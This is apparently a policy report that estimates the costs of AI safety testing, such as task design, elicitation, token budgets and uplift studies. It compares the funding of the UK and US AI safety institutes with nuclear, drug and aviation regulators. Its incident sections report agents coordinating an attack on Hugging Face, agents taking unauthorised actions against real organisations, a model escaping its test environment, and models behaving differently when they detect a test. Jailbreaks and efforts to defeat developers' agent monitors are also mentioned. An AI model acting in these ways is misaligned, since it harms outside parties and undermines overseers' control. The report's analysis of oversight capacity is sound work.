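The institute would spend that before running any model. The 4,050 hours of work are 60 percent more than the 2,529 hours METR needed for its whole original set of about 170 tasks.

The real bill could easily be higher. People succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original set. If the same happened here, getting three successful attempts per task would take six attempts and cost $810,000, assuming that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Higher pay would also raise the bill. METR assumed $150 an hour for human work in a comparison of human and AI costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the original three attempts per task would cost about $608,000.

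An institute could save money by timing fewer people, but a few attempts per task may only be enough to follow a trend in time horizons, not to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less reliable. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

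### Running the model and checking the results

Before the main test, staff must get the model to perform as well as it can, a step called elicitation. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, tries different set-ups on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs.

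Those runs should take about a day, but METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The computers that run the tasks break down, and some tasks need repairs. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens (fragments of words it reads and writes) and whether it cheated by exploiting the scoring. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then examine each one. METR lacks the capacity to cover every release. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

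Most of the cost of elicitation and review is staff time. IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 a year per technical employee works out to about $7,600 a week, assuming 46 working weeks. Four people working on elicitation for two weeks would cost $61,000. Running each of the 50 tasks six times would produce 300 runs, and spending an hour checking each run would cost another $57,000. Reviewers would need software to find the important passages, because an hour is not enough to read a long run in full.

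### The UK institute's study of inference budgets

An inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use on a task, can change both the result and the cost of a test. The UK institute studied this on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The institute ran three generations of Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, both cybersecurity tests, it used existing results, which brought the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

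The researchers gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. When a run grew too long for a model's memory, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

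The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest budget that published tests typically use and the limit in the study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Limit in the study, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
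| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a network | 1 | – | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |

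The two large gains varied widely between models, and on FrontierMath a single task is worth more than eight points.

*More compute, more capability*, UK AISI's July 2026 summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. The software gains in the table are smaller because they start from a much higher budget. Raising the budget therefore helps software testers who stop at 1 million tokens much more than those who already allow several million.

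Fixed token limits understate a model's ability because a model that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that could never do the task. Models run out first on the longest tasks. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. No model finished The Last Ones, the institute's 20-hour network attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

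On the institute's hacking challenges, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 percent. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the newer models' gains mainly to solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, not to using fewer tokens.

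MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This is partly because the longest tasks need the most tokens, and partly because testers can't tell whether a budget was large enough until they try a larger one and see no improvement. The institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model solves no new tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

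Spending more on a test does not always improve an agent's results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents doing security work, doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt, but the success rate rose by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. On an investigation benchmark in the same study, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the crucial clue. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the cost of each success falls at first as budgets grow, then rises as more money goes to runs that have already failed.

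An institute short of money could stop testing at the point where the cost per success is lowest. But for a dangerous ability, it needs to know whether the model can do the task at all, because a determined, well-funded attacker might keep going past that point.

Judging by the institute's token figures, a 27-hour task might need 100 million to 1 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, computing would cost $100 to $1,000 per run, or $30,000 to $300,000 for 300 runs. The price is a guess and depends heavily on discounts for text that the model reads repeatedly. The Decoder reports that METR allowed AI models to spend up to $10,000 on one open-ended research task. If all 300 runs cost that much, the total would be $3 million.

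### Testing safeguards and studying people

Safeguard tests such as the UK institute's anthrax experiment also need specialists to judge whether the answers would actually help an attacker. The conversations in these tests are usually much shorter than the runs in a 27-hour task, so skilled staff probably cost more than computing. Testers also have to repeat the work after a developer fixes a weakness. Four people working for three weeks would cost $91,000, plus the fees of any outside specialists.

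Evaluators have to study people at work to measure uplift, the help that a model gives a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to a new task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6. Paying 60 participants $100 an hour for eight hours in a study like this would cost $48,000.

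Testing whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work would cost far more. The study would need harmless substitute tasks, a supervised laboratory and a comparison group without the model. Paying 100 novices $30 an hour to work full-time for four weeks would cost $480,000. If the laboratory, materials and supervisors cost about the same, the total would be around $1 million.

These studies also take a long time, and their results can be out of date when they appear. By the time METR published its pilot at the end of November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

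### The bill for a year of releases

The table combines these assumptions for one set of long tasks. An institute that also tests biology or chemistry would need other tasks for those subjects.

| Work | Mostly pays for | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing 50 tasks, two weeks each | Staff | Once per set | $760,000 |
| Timing three people on each task | Outside experts | Once per set | $405,000 |
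| Elicitation | Staff | Every model | $61,000 |
| 300 runs | Computing | Every model | $30,000–$300,000 |
| Checking the runs | Staff | Every model | $57,000 |
| Testing safeguards | Staff | Every model | $91,000 |
| Laboratory study with 100 novices | Participants, experts and laboratory | Selected models | About $1 million |

The one-off costs total about $1.2 million. Testing each model costs another $240,000 to $510,000, excluding a laboratory study. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that governments need to repeat evaluations to track changes in abilities and safeguards, so the per-model costs in the lower part of the table matter more as more models are released.

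Anthropic and OpenAI each released three of the models in the main part of the inference-budget study in about ten months. If five developers kept up that pace, they would release 15 to 20 major models a year. Testing 15 of them would cost $3.6 million to $7.6 million, plus a one-off $1.2 million for the tasks if they lasted the whole year, or roughly $320,000 to $590,000 per model. Testing only one model with the same tasks would cost $1.4 million to $1.7 million. Laboratory studies of all 15 would add $15 million, so an institute would probably run them for only one or two.

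### What could make testing cheaper

Several institutes can share the cost of building software and tasks. The UK institute's free tool for Inspect, its shared testing software, stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. In AISI's *Optimal stopping*, stopping early cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without affecting the scores. But the trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, whose questions are much shorter than a 27-hour task, and a plan with only six runs per task has fewer to cut. The tool also collects more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

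Sharing the tasks themselves would save more at the start, since designing them and timing people on them accounts for the whole $1.2 million. But institutes would have to share them privately, because a high score would no longer show much about a model's ability if developers could train on the tasks.

Free model credits would remove most of the computing cost, which in this example is between an eighth and three-fifths of the cost of testing each model. They would not pay for the people who interpret the results. If an institute relied on free credits, the company that made a model could also end up setting the institute's budget for testing it.

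AI can already do some of the work. McFadyen and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to grade answers on two of their benchmarks, and METR uses language models to look for cheating. ErnestScribbler had AI write almost all the code for a reanalysis of METR's data. Designing good tests has been harder for it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If AI halved the time needed to design the 50 tasks, it would save $380,000.

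Letting models grade open-ended work is also risky. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models given Epoch AI's own work tasks preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI graded those tasks by hand. Automatic scoring is safer, and already common, for tasks with a definite answer, such as whether a program runs.

### What makes testing more expensive

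Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so evaluators need more realistic tasks, or several versions of each task that vary in how much they look like a test. In this example, running and checking two versions of every task would add $87,000 to $357,000 per model. Better behaviour in the version that looks more like a test would be a warning sign, but similar behaviour in both wouldn't prove that the model took the other version for real use.

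Short notice before a release also raises costs. AISI warns that evaluations are getting longer while rapid release cycles leave less time for them. An institute can rent more computers to do many runs at once, but it can't split up a single long run in which each step depends on the last. Long runs also matter more for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that these models generally benefit less from dividing the same budget among several shorter attempts. An institute can't hire a trained team for just two weeks, so it has to employ one even in quiet months to be ready whenever a model arrives.

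### Testing costs depend on what a model can do

The costs in the table depend mainly on how long the hardest tasks are, how many models come out and how many kinds of danger an institute wants to cover. None depends directly on what a developer spent on training, so a model that was cheaper to train but had the same abilities would cost just as much to test.

The two kinds of cost are still linked indirectly, because more training spending usually leads to more capable models. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If that continues, tasks at the limit of the best models' ability in late 2027 would take a skilled person about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks would cost about $4 million. If the relationship the UK institute found between task length and tokens still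 held, each run would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens as now.

These costs would be far lower than the cost of the most expensive final training run, but they would be growing faster. That training cost has roughly doubled each year. The total cost of testing would grow more slowly than these costs, because elicitation and safeguard tests don't become ten times harder when tasks become ten times longer, and because falling token prices would offset some of the extra computing.

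Institutes will probably also stop timing people on the longest tasks. METR has tried an alternative on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model faster. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind past improvements, according to The Decoder. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. They cost a small fraction of what it would cost to hire people to repeat the work.

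## Does the spending gap show that public scrutiny is too weak?

Spending ratios are poor evidence of whether public scrutiny is strong enough. A single leading developer will spend 80 to 340 times the UK institute's yearly budget (£66 million, about $89 million) on development compute in 2026, yet the institute has found serious safeguard faults in every model it has tested. But institutes mostly see what developers choose to show them, and more money would not change that. The gap does the most harm to work that grows with developers' computing, such as monitoring what their models do inside the companies.

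### The case that the gap matters

Some of the people most worried about the gap work for governments or advise them. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that sleepless nights came from "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions" that have to respond. Olivia Shen, who runs a technology programme at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, said governments were "losing pace every day". Both were talking about speed rather than budget ratios, but money partly explains the difference in speed. A developer with more money can train more models, and each release gives the testers new work.

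A small staff also has to divide its time. The US center has agreements to test models from five developers, and its 2026 funding of $10 million to $15 million would pay for perhaps 22 to 33 people. That is four to seven people per developer if all of them work on those tests, and fewer if some assess Chinese models, write standards or do accounting.

Developers also decide what outsiders see. They spend much of their money on experiments and internal models that outside testers may never hear about, so the work they keep private can grow with their spending. If public testers are weak, the public has to rely mostly on the companies' own tests. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". President Trump asked them in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor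 them, according to ABC News.

### Why a tester can spend less than a developer

Few people defend small budgets as such, but some think other things matter more than money. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that even British levels of funding might not give the US center the authority to do its job. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, points out in a letter that developers already work with a range of outside researchers and benchmarking organisations, so the government does not have to do all the testing itself (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

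The more basic objection to the ratios is that an institute can find faults in a model without spending as much as the developer spent to build it. Most of a developer's computing budget pays for chips to train models and serve customers, and an institute does neither.

Attacks on models' safeguards can also be quick. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of two leading models, released six months apart, for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. For the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a method that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new method. At IFP's all-in cost of $350,000 a year per technical employee, seven hours of work costs about $1,300, excluding preparation and the years the expert spent developing the skill.

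The effort rose about fortyfold in six months. Another increase of the same size would bring the cost to about $53,000 per attack, and a third to about $2 million. There is some evidence that the cost hasn't risen that much. In spring 2026 the UK institute's red team, the staff who simulate attackers, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one on biology, because developers usually guard against biological misuse more heavily than hacking.

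A bigger training budget doesn't seem to make safeguards harder to test. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on the models succeeded. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. For this kind of testing, it would be better to compare the institute's budget with developers' spending on safeguards than with their spending on training, but the companies don't appear to publish what they spend on safeguards.

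This argument applies best to finding faults, because a single successful test can prove that a fault exists. A failed test doesn't prove that a model is safe, so an institute that wants to show that a model *cannot* help with a dangerous task has to try much harder, with more computing and more specialists. Its budget matters much more for that work.

### What the institutes have found

The UK institute tested more than 30 frontier systems between November 2023 and December 2025, a little over one a month, and found universal jailbreaks in all of them. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director at the time (Beaumont, 2025), also lists dozens of vulnerabilities the institute found in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants.

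Beaumont also reports 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, found with the security company Gray Swan. These appear to come from a public competition in which outsiders attacked the agents, so many are probably variations on the same attack. Still, a competition lets an institute with about a hundred technical staff get many more people attacking models at low cost.

It is harder to tell how much safer this work made the models. Developers fix faults that the institute reports, and the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours came after several companies had added new layers of protection. But nobody knows how many of those faults the companies would have found by themselves. The institute also still found a universal jailbreak in every model it tested, which is a little discouraging after two years of finding and fixing faults.

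The US center, CAISI, says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers in August 2024. One model can go through several evaluations, so this total doesn't show that CAISI is more productive than its British counterpart. Some of the models were still unreleased when CAISI announced the total. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure a model's abilities without first having to get past its refusals.

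The center has also tested Chinese models, which it can do without the developer's help once the models are public. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in November 2025, was China's most capable model at the time but behind the leading American ones. The two institutes tested its successor, Kimi K3, together in July 2026 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* within 11 days of the model's release. The leading US models took control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

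System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, give a rougher comparison of the two institutes. Transformer looked at the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. By Transformer's count, the US center has about $15 million in funding for 2026, and the UK institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

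If the difference in money explains the difference in results, a budget increase of tens of millions of dollars could matter a lot to the center, even though it would barely change the ratio to a developer's spending. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The center's findings may have reached the companies through classified channels, or the companies may not have credited them.

### What the institutes missed and others found

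In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Hugging Face fought off the attack itself. An institute that tests finished models could not have caught the attack as it happened, because it took place during OpenAI's own experiments and involved a model the company used only internally.

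OpenAI invited METR to carry out the investigation that followed, which gives a rare view of how much capacity such work takes. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

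A larger institute would be better for work like reading all 1,300 transcripts. If one person needs a full day to read a transcript properly, three people would need nearly two working years to read them all. A hundred people, about the size of the UK institute's technical staff, could finish in 13 working days if they did nothing else.

Computing probably cost more than staff. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Paying three people at IFP's rate for the four weeks between their first visit and publication would cost about $91,000. The US center could not easily pay that computing bill itself, because $400,000 is 4 percent of its $10 million for the year.

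The UK institute also had an incident in summer 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it does not think the actions did any real harm.

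AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agents' actions as "sustained", so nobody seems to have stopped them straight away. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the actions were also more severe than the institute had expected. The institute deserves credit for finding and disclosing the problem, but it needs enough staff to supervise its tests as well as design them. In October it said that work on securing the tests was unfinished.

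Other people have found faults in models while spending very little. Academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-making instructions by writing their requests as poetry. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. An outside researcher reported the escape a few weeks after the two governments had published their evaluation of the same model.

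### Access, time and legal power

OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation. It limited the period the investigators could examine and excluded a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from the published account. METR took no payment and wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Though it didn't have to, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after an initial two-day visit and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

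METR also admits it knew that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A safety institute that depends on voluntary access has the same problem, however large its budget. One reader commenting on an online copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted the law to require outside investigations of serious incidents if companies would not agree to editorial independence and the access that US transport accident investigators get.

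METR says a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Money would help with all but the interviews, but the company would first have to agree to all four steps.

Institutes get some access to what happens inside the companies. The US center has tested unreleased models, and AISI's *Blog* describes a team that tries to defeat the systems developers use to monitor their own agents. Both arrangements are voluntary. A bigger institute might get more access, since developers have more reason to cooperate with testers who give them useful findings. But a company can still refuse access when it has the most to hide.

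Developers also mostly decide how much time an institute has to test a model before release. If a developer allows three days, more money will not make the longest test runs finish sooner. The deadline is stricter for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model.

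In the United States, one part of the Commerce Department tests models and another can restrict them. In mid-2026 the department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The US center seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. Doubling the center's staff would not have given it any authority over the order.

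The UK institute has no power to block a release either, but it has better connections in government. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and when Transformer compared the two bodies in July 2026, Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Ministers are therefore more likely to hear about a serious finding, though they may have no legal means to act on it.

### The US center stops publishing

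In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. It left the NSA's director to decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

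The halt was partial, since the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 came out in July. But Khanna complained in August that the center no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration had asked it to study in its own AI plan. In November ABC News still said the center had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had by then been asked to report informally to a White House office.

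The spending ratios reflect none of this. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was continuing its usual evaluations and research. But Congress, outside researchers and the public could check less of its work than before.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help an attacker. The UK institute also keeps much of its research private. Budd, who supports a larger role for the NSA in testing, still wanted the center to publish as much as possible, partly so that American businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese models.

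The reporting line to the White House is harder to judge. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. Being closer to the president could give the center some of the influence it lacks, but the administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, Burns's former employer. A center in that position may find it difficult to report something the White House doesn't want to hear.

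British practice has been more open so far. In September the UK institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the company's earlier models to make unauthorised attacks on software that other people rely on. The institute published this even though it depends on OpenAI for early access to models.

### Where the gap matters most

Spending ratios are most informative for continuous monitoring, because developers that do more computing have more activity to monitor. In the July incident, agents set up their main message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, and most of the activity had ended two days after that. The experiment behind it had launched tens of thousands of agents. To notice in time, outsiders would have needed live access to OpenAI's records, software to search them and people on duty, perhaps as evaluators working inside the company.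 They would have needed the same at every other developer. An institute with the US center's budget could not monitor every developer this way, even if all the companies agreed.

The spending gap also matters for tests that need a lot of computing. The cost per model is still small compared with the cost of training, but an institute has to pay it for each developer and each kind of danger, and the hardest tasks keep getting longer. A small institute can run a few of these tests well but has to skip the rest.

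Original safety research suffers for a similar reason. Studying how a dangerous tendency develops often requires training models, sometimes many times, and developers have their greatest advantage in training. The UK institute has got round this by working with them. In October 2025 it published, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, what was then the largest study of "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Joint research gives a public body access to experiments it could not afford, but the company can decline any project whose results might embarrass it.

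The spending gap matters least for testing safeguards by attacking them, assessing models that anyone can download, building shared testing tools and advising ministers. A few very good people can do much of this work with modest computing power. An institute can still be too small, though. If a team of 25 loses one specialist in biological weapons, it may have nobody left who can tell whether a model's answer would work.

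## How are regulators of other risky technologies staffed and paid for?

Three established US regulators have budgets of roughly 2 to 5 percent of what their industries spend on the activity the regulator checks. The UK institute's budget is 0.1 to 0.2 percent of developers' spending on development compute, and the US center's is 0.01 to 0.02 percent. The gap is partly due to the regulators also licensing products and being able to refuse approval. Two of the three regulators get most of their money from the companies they regulate. The third gets almost none that way, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, with disastrous results.

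### Three regulators and two institutes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects 95 commercial reactors. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists a budget of $971.5 million and 2,802 full-time staff for fiscal year 2026. Fees cover 84 percent of the budget. About $412 million and 1,380 of the staff are assigned directly to operating reactors.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Its human drugs programme has $2.5 billion and 6,929 staff in 2026, and 73 percent of the money comes from fees, according to the FDA's budget documents.

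The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Aircraft Certification Service approves aircraft designs and oversees the factories that build them. Congress gave it $379.2 million for 2026, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter* (2026). The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* does not list the service's staff separately, but the larger safety organisation it belongs to has a budget of about $241,000 per employee. At that rate, the service would have around 1,600 people. Manufacturers pay almost nothing for certification. Most of the FAA's operating money comes from a trust fund funded by taxes on airline tickets and fuel.

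The table divides each body's budget by what its industry spends in a year on the activity the body checks. The industry figures are rough. American reactors generate about 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a cost of a little over 3 cents each, or about $25 billion in total. The drug industry's American trade association has reported that its members spend around $100 billion a year on research. The figure for civil aircraft development, $8 billion to $15 billion, is a guess based on Boeing's research budget of $3 billion to $4 billion. The figure for AI is 25 to 60 percent of the $175 billion that the five largest developers may spend on computing in 2026.

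| Body | Budget, 2026 | Staff | Share from industry fees | Industry spending | Budget as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, operating reactors | $412 million | 1,380 | 84% (whole agency) | $25 billion | 1.6% |
| FDA, human drugs | $2.5 billion | 6,929 | 73% | $100 billion | 2.5% |
| FAA, aircraft certification | $379 million | About 1,600, estimated | Almost none | $8–15 billion | 2.5–4.7% |
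| UK institute | $89 million (£66 million) | More than 100 technical | None known | $44–105 billion | 0.08–0.2% |
| US center | $10 million | About 22, estimated | None known | $44–105 billion | 0.01–0.02% |

The NRC's figure excludes headquarters costs such as computers and offices. Adding a proportionate share of these costs would raise the figure to about $610 million, or 2.4 percent.

On this measure, the regulators have 8 to 55 times as much as the UK institute and 70 to 500 times as much as the US center. The comparison is very different when funding is divided by the number of reactors or models each body has to check. The NRC spends $4.3 million and employs about 15 people per operating reactor. If the five developers together release 15 major models a year, the UK institute has $5.9 million per model, more than the NRC has per reactor, and the US center has about $670,000.

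The second comparison makes the UK institute look better funded than it is, because it divides the institute's whole budget, including grants and alignment research, by the number of models. It also treats a model as equivalent to a reactor, though engineers have studied the same few types of reactor for half a century. But it shows that the percentages are low partly because AI developers spend so much on chips.

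### Why licensing takes more people

The three regulators decide whether a company may operate a reactor, sell a drug or build an aircraft. Each decision has legal consequences, so a regulator needs staff to write rules, hear appeals and keep records that will stand up in court. It also has to keep checking after it grants approval, and the NRC's 2027 budget request includes 280 staff to inspect operating plants, about three per reactor. Safety institutes do little of this legal and inspection work.

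The NRC's research arm is the part of the regulator most like an AI safety institute. It checks safety claims and studies problems that may arise later, such as ageing reactor parts. Its reactor research has a budget of $61.7 million and 156 staff in 2026. That budget is smaller than the UK institute's total budget but six times the US center's. Comparing the institutes with entire regulators therefore exaggerates the UK's shortfall much more than the US's.

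The power to refuse approval also saves a regulator money. A drug company has to run its own clinical trials, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and submit the results to the FDA, whose staff mostly analyse them. An AI safety institute usually can't demand evidence, so it has to produce its own. An institute with a small budget and the legal power to require specified tests might learn more than a better-funded one that depends on developers inviting it to test their models.

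Some regulators run their own tests. ABC News compares AI testing to that of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The institutes do similar work, but the agency's standards are binding and it can buy any car it wants to test.

### How drug companies pay for their own reviews

Until 1992 taxpayers funded almost all FDA drug review, and companies complained of long waits. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge companies fees in return for commitments on review speed. Congress must renew the program every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates new commitments with the industry.

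A company pays a fee when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and then an annual fee for each approved product. For biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines), RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists an application fee of about $1.12 million when clinical data are required and an annual fee of about $196,000. The fees for original drugs are several times higher.

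Congress sets both the FDA's taxpayer funding and its fee total in the annual appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*. The agency may spend the fees only if taxpayer funding for drug review stays above a minimum, so Congress can reduce its own contribution but cannot replace it entirely with fees. The president's 2027 request would raise fee income for human drugs by $92 million and cut taxpayer funding by $53 million.

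The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA had used the fees to hire more reviewers. In 2003, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded that approval times depended more on the number of reviewers than on who paid them. Public funding could presumably have sped up reviews just as much, but for years Congress had not provided the money.

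Prescription drug fees pay for 2,820 of the 5,813 staff at the FDA's drug center, according to the FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. But fee income doesn't protect those jobs. After mass layoffs at the agency in 2025, the number of fee-funded staff in the human drugs programme fell from 5,812 to 4,927, or 15 percent, even though fee income rose by 6 percent. A safety institute funded by developers could lose staff in the same way if ministers or a president decided to shrink it.

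### Does fee money make a regulator too friendly?

Critics worry that an agency will go easy on companies that pay its salaries. The National Law Review reports that fees made up a record share of the FDA's funding in 2026, nearly 51 percent, and that the agency's current leadership seems to have softened an earlier stance against industry influence.

The evidence on drug safety is mixed. GAO found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of 3.5 percent of the drugs approved between 1993 and 2000, compared with 3.1 percent of those approved in the eight years before the fees. With so few withdrawals in each period, that difference could easily be chance.

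In 2008, Carpenter and two co-authors found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later, or to need a severe safety warning, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, the deadline is the likely cause, because it might push reviewers to approve a doubtful drug instead of asking for more evidence. Congress could have paid for drug review through fees without agreeing to deadlines, but the companies would have had less reason to support the law.

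Companies could most plausibly gain influence through the negotiation every five years. A reviewer doesn't know which company's fee paid for this month's salary, and a company can't withhold the fee because it dislikes a decision. But in the negotiation, the industry helps decide what the agency promises to do with the money. FDA's *FY 2023 – FY 2027 PDUFA Five-Year Financial Plan* describes a system for reporting on those commitments. A regulator that has to report on its speed may give less attention to work without a deadline, such as watching for side effects after approval.

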